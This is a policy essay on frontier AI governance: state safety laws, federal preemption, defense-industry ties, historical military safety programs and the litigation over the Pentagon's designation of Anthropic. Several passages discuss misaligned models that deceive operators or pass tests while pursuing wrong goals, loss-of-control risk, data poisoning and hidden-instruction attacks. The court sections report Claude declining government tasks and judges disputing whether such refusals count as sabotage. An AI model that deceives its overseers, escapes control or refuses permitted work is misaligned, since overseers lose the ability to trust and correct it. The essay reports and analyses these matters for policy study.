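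California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects some whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. A state free of the Pentagon's influence can therefore still be exposed to influence from the labs.

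In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, and "kill switches" for shutting models down. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that state law still sets no standard a model must meet before release. He also cites an estimate that only 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation in California, which limits how many meetings they can attend, even though anyone may join an issue network.

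New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also come about in one of three ways:

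- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to the same article. New York is still setting up enforcement of its law. Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce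 RAISE Act*, 2026).

New York's list is some evidence against the idea of a closed defense alliance. Legislators with no military budget put weapons and cyberattack at the top, just as a military buyer would. This suggests that the federal government could focus on the same dangers for an ordinary reason, such as how severe the harm would be. New York also included loss of control, which a closed alliance would tend to neglect. However, the definition leaves out surveillance, because a government could use a model to watch millions of people without killing or injuring anyone or damaging property.

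The federal government has tried to block state regulation of AI. President Trump issued an order against burdensome state AI laws on December 11, 2025, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the bill would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year.

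Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer advocates joined the backlash against the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the varied state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, though a federal standard could follow. This dispute looks much more like Heclo's energy debate than Cater's sugar program. Obernolte chairs a research and technology subcommittee, so the draft is poor evidence that the defense committees are leading the attack on state laws.

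### Europe, funders, employees and the public

The European Union can regulate American labs because they sell their models there. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A lab can't escape the act by signing a defense contract, because a system sold for both military and civilian purposes still has to comply. But the act doesn't cover AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it gives European officials no say over what an army does with a purely military version.

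Philanthropic funders pay people to work on AI safety outside the labs and the government. These people move easily between employers, as the author list of the report by Singer and colleagues shows. By the time the report appeared in November 2026, two of its writers had gone to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and another to California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under SB 53. A fourth had joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers had joined OpenAI. This constant movement resembles what Heclo described. It also means that the labs can hire the people best able to criticize them, and an investigator who looked only at the moves to Anthropic and OpenAI would call it a revolving door.

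Employees can object from inside the companies. In February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter asking their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The protest brought the terms to public attention, but OpenAI still reached an agreement for classified use within days, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over it. Such employees have little legal protection. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) shows that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies as a whistleblower. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who objected to a military contract might not qualify.

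The public's priorities differ from those one would expect in a defense alliance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers, while slightly under half rated competition with China as extremely or very important. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

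The poll matters for the account of the public interest based on what majorities choose. If the defense committees put the race with China ahead of human control, they could not easily claim to be following public opinion. But respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them. Few thought either party was better at handling AI, so the poll gives little sign of how their concern would affect their votes. In Heclo's terms, most of them are only paying attention and do not belong to the network.

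### A closed circle inside an open field

Secrecy is the main difficulty for this view. Heclo's network was open because anyone could join by following the issue and learning the arguments. Classified work requires a security clearance and a reason to see the material, and the government decides who meets both requirements. Most of the groups with no defense stake can influence how the labs develop models for the public, but they have much less influence over what the military does with the models.

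| Group | What it can influence | Where its influence stops |
|---|---|---|
| State legislatures | Developers' safety plans, incident reports and penalties | The Constitution prevents states from regulating the Pentagon's own operations |
| European Union | Testing and risk controls for models sold in Europe | Purely military systems fall outside the AI Act |
| Philanthropic funders | Research and policy work outside the labs | Researchers without clearances can't examine classified uses |
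| Lab employees | Recruitment, reputation and warnings from inside | Few have clearances, and those who do can't lawfully publish what they see |
| Unions and the public | Elections and civilian legislation | They know only what officials, companies or leakers tell them |

Civilian law also allows some secrecy. New York exempts incident reports under the RAISE Act from its public records law. Developers may also redact their transparency reports to protect national security, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. There are good reasons for both rules, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help the next attacker. But they also mean that a state official may know about a danger that outside researchers cannot study.

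Baumgartner and Jones describe how the losing side in a dispute can take it elsewhere. Secrecy also makes this harder, because someone has to know the dispute exists first. If a lab and a Pentagon office quietly agree to remove a refusal from a model used for classified intelligence analysis, outsiders who might have objected won't know there is anything to contest.

Supporters of the pluralist view have a partial answer. A secret arrangement lasts only while everyone inside it is content, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in 2026 brought the terms of military use to the attention of employees at rival labs, the press and the courts. Members of Congress outside the Armed Services Committees, including those on the intelligence committees, also have access to classified information. Because the military buys much the same models as everyone else, a weakness that researchers find in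 the public version is often in the Pentagon's version too.

That last point works well for dangers that come from the model itself, such as misalignment or an ability to help with cyberattacks, but not for surveillance, which depends on what data an agency feeds into the model and whom it decides to watch. The pluralist view is therefore convincing for most of the safety agenda and weakest on surveillance, where the Pentagon has the most direct conflict of interest. To defend the view there, its supporters would need an example of people with no defense stake changing the terms on which the military uses a model for classified work, not just learning what those terms are.

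## The view that defense ties make AI safer

If outsiders can't see how the military uses a model for classified work, the model's safety depends largely on whether the military wants it to be safe. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that militaries have a selfish reason to want rules for AI. Whatever anyone thinks about the ethics of autonomy, they will need rules because they want their weapons to work as intended.

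Scharre's example is the Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Humans were "in the loop" both times, but automation was part of the reason they didn't understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, a more serious loss than a company usually suffers when a chatbot gives it a bad answer.

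People who hold this view also think the military knows more about threats. Its planners assume that an intelligent enemy will attack whatever they buy. Scharre lists ways to attack an AI system, such as poisoning its training data, hiding malicious instructions in what it reads, or planting false information for it to find. He also describes a model that secretly pursues its own goals as a new kind of insider threat. Armed forces have long experience with disloyal insiders, so this description could let them treat misalignment as a familiar problem.

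The labs make similar arguments. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that AI would bring new risks and that it wanted the people defending the United States to have the best tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had also wanted technical safeguards on the models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. One aim of Anthropic's 2025 agreement was to reduce the risk of adversaries using AI, according to *Pentagon awards Anthropic $200 million AI contract for national security*. Even during its later dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wrote that it would strongly prefer to keep serving the military with two safeguards in place. These companies were selling a product, so their statements are better evidence of how they justify the work than of its effects.

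Military caution also has limits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) observes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities but that better technology can make them overconfident. A country that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack is less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. By the same logic, fear of falling behind could make a military less careful. War adds to the pressure. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes commanders getting software updates within days and adoption outpacing training and oversight.

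The history of defense technology is a better test of this view than anyone's stated motives. In four cases, defense institutions tried to make a dangerous or unreliable technology safer.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The idea gained support after inspectors visited American weapons at allied bases in Europe. On one German runway they found an aircraft carrying live nuclear bombs, with a German pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry outside. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

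The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. President Kennedy overruled them in June 1962. His memorandum, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, committed the government to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces. The services eventually accepted the locks because the locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them.

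The first models were mechanical combination locks. A later version had four digits, so two people could each hold half the combination. Designers worried that a thief would wire around the lock, so they buried it deep inside the weapon. More advanced versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

The links reduced the danger of theft and unauthorized use. They could not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false alarm, and preventing accidental explosions required separate devices. Adoption was slow. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no links. Installation finished two years later, about 14 years after Kennedy's order.

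This case supports the view only in part, because the armed forces resisted the safety device. Kennedy, weapons scientists and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed for it. Baumgartner and Jones describe that same committee as part of the closed nuclear alliance, so a committee can evidently be close to an industry and still force a safety measure on the military.

### System safety

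The military had more reason of its own to develop system safety engineering. Leveson (2013) writes in *An Introduction to System Safety* that when the Air Force built its early Atlas and Titan missiles, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one part, and nobody was responsible for how the parts worked together. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but the missiles had no pilots, and investigators traced many of the losses to flaws in design, operations and management.

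The next missile, Minuteman, was the first weapon whose contract required a formal safety program. Engineers drew diagrams called fault trees, starting with a disaster and working backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. They then tried to design the hazard out, or to control it if they couldn't, and recorded what they had done. The approach became a military standard, MIL-STD-882, in the 1960s, according to *The History of System Safety*. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA modeled its own safety program largely on the military's, often using the same engineers and companies.

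This was quick compared with the nuclear locks. The failures were spectacular, the Air Force paid for them, and the contractors could carry the methods into civilian spaceflight. Leveson thinks the field arose in defense and space because those programs kept using unproven technology, while commercial aviation and nuclear power changed their designs slowly. In this respect, frontier AI is much more like the missile programs than like commercial aviation or nuclear power.

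The methods were weaker on software. Engineers developed them for mostly electromechanical systems, and Leveson found them a poor fit for later systems that depended on software. In most software-related accidents, the software does exactly what its designers intended. Each component of NASA's Mars Polar Lander worked as specified, but NASA lost the lander because of how the landing-leg sensors interacted with the program that shut off the engines.

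Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system rather than of its individual components. For example, nobody can call a valve safe without knowing what it is attached to. Similarly, an AI model could pass every accuracy test and still be dangerous when a hurried analyst uses it. Leveson's conclusion gives some support from within the defense tradition to Khlaaf and West, who criticize tests that ignore the setting in which someone will use the model.

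### The Orange Book

The closest precedent for the Pentagon's current relationship with the labs is its attempt in the 1980s to improve the security of commercial computers. By 1970, the Air Force wanted to keep classified information on machines that people without clearances also used. Its experts warned that no existing system could do this securely. After a decade of research on special systems, the Pentagon decided to grade commercial products instead. It considered putting the center that would evaluate them in the Commerce Department's standards agency, but chose the National Security Agency.

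The center published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. Grades ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for a mathematically verified design. Products at C2 had to keep records of what users did and let owners control who could open a file. From B1 upward, products also had to enforce classification labels, so that a program couldn't copy secret information into a file that an uncleared person could read. Officials expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up.

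Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product. Only 15 were at B2 or higher. Civilian customers did not want the label system, which proved almost unusable in an experiment with military email. A major manufacturer canceled its high-security product in 1990 because the market was too small. By then the government had lowered its goal to "C2 by '92", and the number of C2 products grew.

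Lipner reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later led Microsoft's secure development program. He gives the book some credit for basic access controls that are now common, but leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. He thinks the harm probably outweighed the benefit. The evaluators demanded a lot of paperwork, and in the late 1990s independent researchers showed that evaluated products stood up to attack no better than others. The book's criteria covered security features but missed many of the ordinary programming errors that attackers exploit.

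The government's share of the market was too small to change how companies built their products. A Pentagon safety standard for AI could also fail to change them unless the labs' civilian customers want it too. If companies build a safer version only for the military, the public gains little.

### Proving software secure

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, took a different approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, or HACMS. It paid researchers to write software along with mathematical proofs that whole classes of errors were absent. (DARPA has since funded research on AI itself.)

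Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, explain how the agency tested the results. Professional hackers first had six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter and its source code, and they took control of it in flight. The researchers then rewrote most of its software and proved, among other things, that it would reject any message without valid credentials. The hackers had another six weeks but could not take control of it.

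In the next, harder test, the researchers divided the onboard computer into two compartments using seL4, a small operating system core whose separation properties other researchers had already proved. One compartment held the critical software. The other ran unproven camera software, and the hackers received full control of it. They wrecked the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The same approach worked on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. DARPA later let them attack the helicopter with two pilots on board, and the hackers failed again.

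The proofs protected against remote attacks that exploited programming errors, but they assumed that the hardware worked and that the attacker had no physical access to the vehicle. Building seL4 took two person-years, and proving its roughly 10,000 lines of code correct took another 11. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would begin to require such proofs, and that companies would then use their new skills to make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. Years later, Aviation Week reported that DARPA's director was still urging the defense industry to adopt the method. Military Embedded Systems reported that by a later DARPA meeting, users included Amazon's cloud business and the Air Force.

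Nobody can prove a language model correct in this way, because nobody can write down exactly what the correct answer to every request would be. But engineers could prove properties of the software around a model, including the barriers that separate it from other systems. This would help with misalignment as well as hacking, since a barrier that holds against an attacker with full control of one compartment should also hold against a model that misbehaves inside that compartment. DARPA deserves only part of the credit, because the two achievements that persuaded it to fund the program, seL4 and a compiler proven correct, came from civilian research institutes in Australia and France.

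### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already has a safety rule for weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Its first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also required rigorous hardware and software checks, and realistic tests during development and under operational conditions. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's 2023 update left the core of the rule unchanged. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption.

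CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an interview in which Horowitz, who oversaw the update, called the directive's basic approach sound. The review can also help the people who want the weapon. One person told Breaking Defense (2023) that program managers could go ahead more easily once they knew which criteria they had to meet. That fits the view's central claim that good safety rules can speed up adoption.

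However, the directive has large gaps. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and it leaves out cyber weapons. Some defensive systems need no senior review, including supervised ones that intercept sudden attacks on a base, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Officials can also waive the review for urgent military need (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, and in 2023 Breaking Defense still could not tell whether any had. The public therefore had no example of the review stopping or changing a weapon.

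The bigger gap for frontier AI is that the directive covers weapons, not language models that only advise a person by sorting intelligence or suggesting targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that errors in such systems can lead to strikes on the wrong target even when a human is formally in control. It recommends that the Pentagon set standards for reliability and monitoring when it buys them.

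### Cutting the testers

A Senate proposal would write the directive's review into law and give part of the work to the Pentagon's operational test office. Congress created that office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun failed its tests. The office reports directly to the secretary of defense and Congress, which gives it some independence from the military services that want the weapons.

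In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian staff. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), described some of the office's work as redundant and an obstacle to getting the best systems to troops quickly. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's budget by about two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

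GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists, by area, 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June, and 45 in January 2026. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same audit for a starting figure of 126. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. It said troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

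Fast-track programs get even less attention. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a track for rapid prototyping and fielding. GAO heard concerns that the services might be using this track and other prototype efforts to avoid operational testing. AI models bought as prototypes could go untested in the same way.

These cuts weaken the idea that the buyer suffers when systems fail. Soldiers would have to rely on a faulty weapon, but officials decided how many people should test it. Those officials were under pressure to show they were moving quickly, and they may have left by the time a weapon fails. An author in War on the Rocks agrees with Scharre that operators refuse AI they don't trust, but warns that the Pentagon now favors suppliers that impose fewer constraints and lacks the capacity to check what any of them deliver.

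The cuts alone don't show capture. Hegseth's order relied on an internal review, and a wish for speed could explain it. In August 2026, Warren and other members of the two Armed Services Committees asked whether defense industry representatives had helped choose which programs to drop from oversight. Proof that they had would come much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard.

People who think defense ties help safety can reply that the cuts are a political decision that Congress can reverse. The fiscal 2026 NDAA already requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the number of authorized positions rose by half between June 2025 and January 2026. Scharre also argues that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a culture that resists change slow the military down, rather than safety rules, and that the Pentagon's methods for checking AI need to catch up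 with its speed. If he is right, cutting testers saves little time. But this reply is about what the Pentagon could do for safety, and the staffing figures are still evidence of its record so far.

### Safe for whom?

Even a well-tested system may be safe only for its user. A commander wants a model that follows orders, gives accurate answers and resists enemy interference. A surveillance system could do all of that and still threaten the people it watches. Scharre's own examples illustrate the problem. Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. Because a runaway cyber weapon mostly harms other people, its owner may not care enough to prevent that harm.

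The best response is that the military and the public use much the same models. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* treats this overlap as a danger because it makes military systems harder to control. But it could also let the public benefit from improvements made for the military. If a lab makes a model better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document, a hospital benefits as much as an intelligence agency, provided the lab includes the fix in its public version.

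| Danger | What defense ties could improve | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for attack | Knowledge of how enemies operate, and tests by skilled attackers | Abilities the military wants for its own attacks |
| Theft of models | Stronger security and better warning of foreign spies | Little, if civilian versions get the same protection |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Monitoring and barriers for models that deceive or disobey operators | Models that faithfully carry out harmful orders |
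| Unreliability in use | Tests in realistic conditions, against a defined task | Civilian tasks the military has no reason to test |
| Surveillance and concentration of power | Almost nothing | The main danger, since a more reliable system also watches people more effectively |
| Everyday harms to users | Almost nothing | Fraud, sexual images and unhealthy attachment to chatbots |

Misalignment is the hardest of these to predict. The Air Force learned from its missiles because they exploded, but CNAS (2026) explains in a second analysis why a misaligned model may give no such warning. The model can do well in tests because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behavior there, and the wrong behavior may appear only in real use. Making the model more capable could then increase the harm, as when a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets gets better at finding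 them. A buyer who acts only after a visible failure could therefore trust a misaligned model more with every test it passes.

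## The view that the Pentagon is coercing the labs

In the winter of 2025–2026, Anthropic argued to the Pentagon that its model Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably on its own, and it refused to permit that use or the mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. His order casts doubt on the assumption, held by people who expect defense ties to make AI safer, that the military will listen when a supplier warns that a model isn't ready for a job.

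The coercion view rests on what political scientists call state autonomy, the idea that officials have aims of their own and can sometimes impose them on even very large companies. Neither Cater's subgovernments nor Heclo's issue networks would lead us to expect coercion. An agency in a subgovernment, or iron triangle, protects its suppliers because it needs them as allies, and an agency in an issue network has to persuade people it can't command. If Pentagon officials did impose their aims on the labs, contracts that look like signs of an alliance may show only that the labs thought refusing would be worse.

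Every big customer makes demands, so it is hard to tell coercion from tough bargaining. American courts make a helpful distinction between a government's contractual power and its sovereign power. A government uses contractual power when it ends a contract or awards it to someone else, as any buyer could, and sovereign power when it restricts how other people deal with the supplier, which no private buyer has the power to do.

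Burke Kappler, a lawyer at the technology trade group CCIA, makes the legal case for this view in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that a law against foreign espionage has become "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". CCIA had already taken Anthropic's side in court. So had Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs for the company. All of these supporters thought the government had gone too far, though backing Anthropic in court doesn't commit them to a general theory of how Washington works.

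### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

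In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, whose office had recently taken over CDAO. Amodei wrote that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

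On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry. In his AI strategy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Until then, a lab could try to negotiate its own limits. Under the directive, the Pentagon could use a lab's AI for anything the law did not prohibit, even if the lab objected.

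Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

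The two threats make more sense as leverage than as judgments about Claude. Either one would have made the consequences of refusing worse, but together they seem to imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump announced the government-wide ban and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

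### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth presented the government as the victim of pressure, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made the argument more carefully. He argued that a company is free to criticize the government and turn down its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems and still keep a "private veto" over lawful operations, because the terms of war are for officials who answer to the public to decide.

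Michael supplied the best evidence for this. He declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company's approval. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully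 autonomous weapons. On this account, it was defending a principle rather than seeking those uses.

The principle is serious, because few people would want a company's chief executive to decide which military operations go ahead, and a rule that protected Anthropic's limits would also protect limits that most Americans disliked. But the argument only justifies switching suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to make easy. It doesn't explain why the government should also drive away Anthropic's other customers.

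The word "lawful" may also cover uses that Congress never considered whether to allow. If an agency may legally hold many separate records about each American, for example, a model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Under an "any lawful use" term, the executive branch's own lawyers would decide whether this was lawful, often in secret. The Pentagon's appeal to elected government, which is strong where Congress has made a choice, is therefore weaker where the law is simply old.

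### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Hegseth had relied on Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from the NDAA for fiscal 2011, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to file two separate suits, both on March 9.

Lin took the case under the older law, along with the challenges to Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. To prove First Amendment retaliation, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. Lin found the motive in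 officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in a four-page memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin disagreed. The two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and praised Claude, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the quarrel became public. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed danger.

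The technical case against Anthropic weakened as the lawsuit went on. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before use. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a later version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

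Section 3252 applies when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise undermine it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, and an open argument over contract terms is not one. She also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards in the law. It required him to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but his six identical letters to committees did not do so. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

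Lin held that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and she did not order it to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits. The strongest evidence of coercion is therefore Hegseth's order to contractors. It reached private business unrelated to the military, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Someone could reject Lin's findings about motive and still accept that the order went beyond what a customer can do.

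### "Manipulate" and "deny"

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to pause the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war. On September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

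The 2018 act has a broader definition than Section 3252. The older law requires an adversary, while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that the definition should require ill intent because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind.

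The majority rejected this by giving two of the verbs a neutral meaning. As CCIA explains, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, a company that builds restrictions into a model controls how the model works, and if those restrictions stop the military from using the model for some task, the company has declined to allow that use. The company's motive doesn't matter, because the majority wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

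It also relied on past refusals. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users. In the California case, the government had cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff were using the ordinary commercial version. Lin gave it little weight because Anthropic had worked to fix the problem and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result. The D.C. majority was more worried about the effects of a refusal in combat. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

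Henderson used the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's history in Congress, and reached the opposite result. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). She also warned in her dissent that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article".

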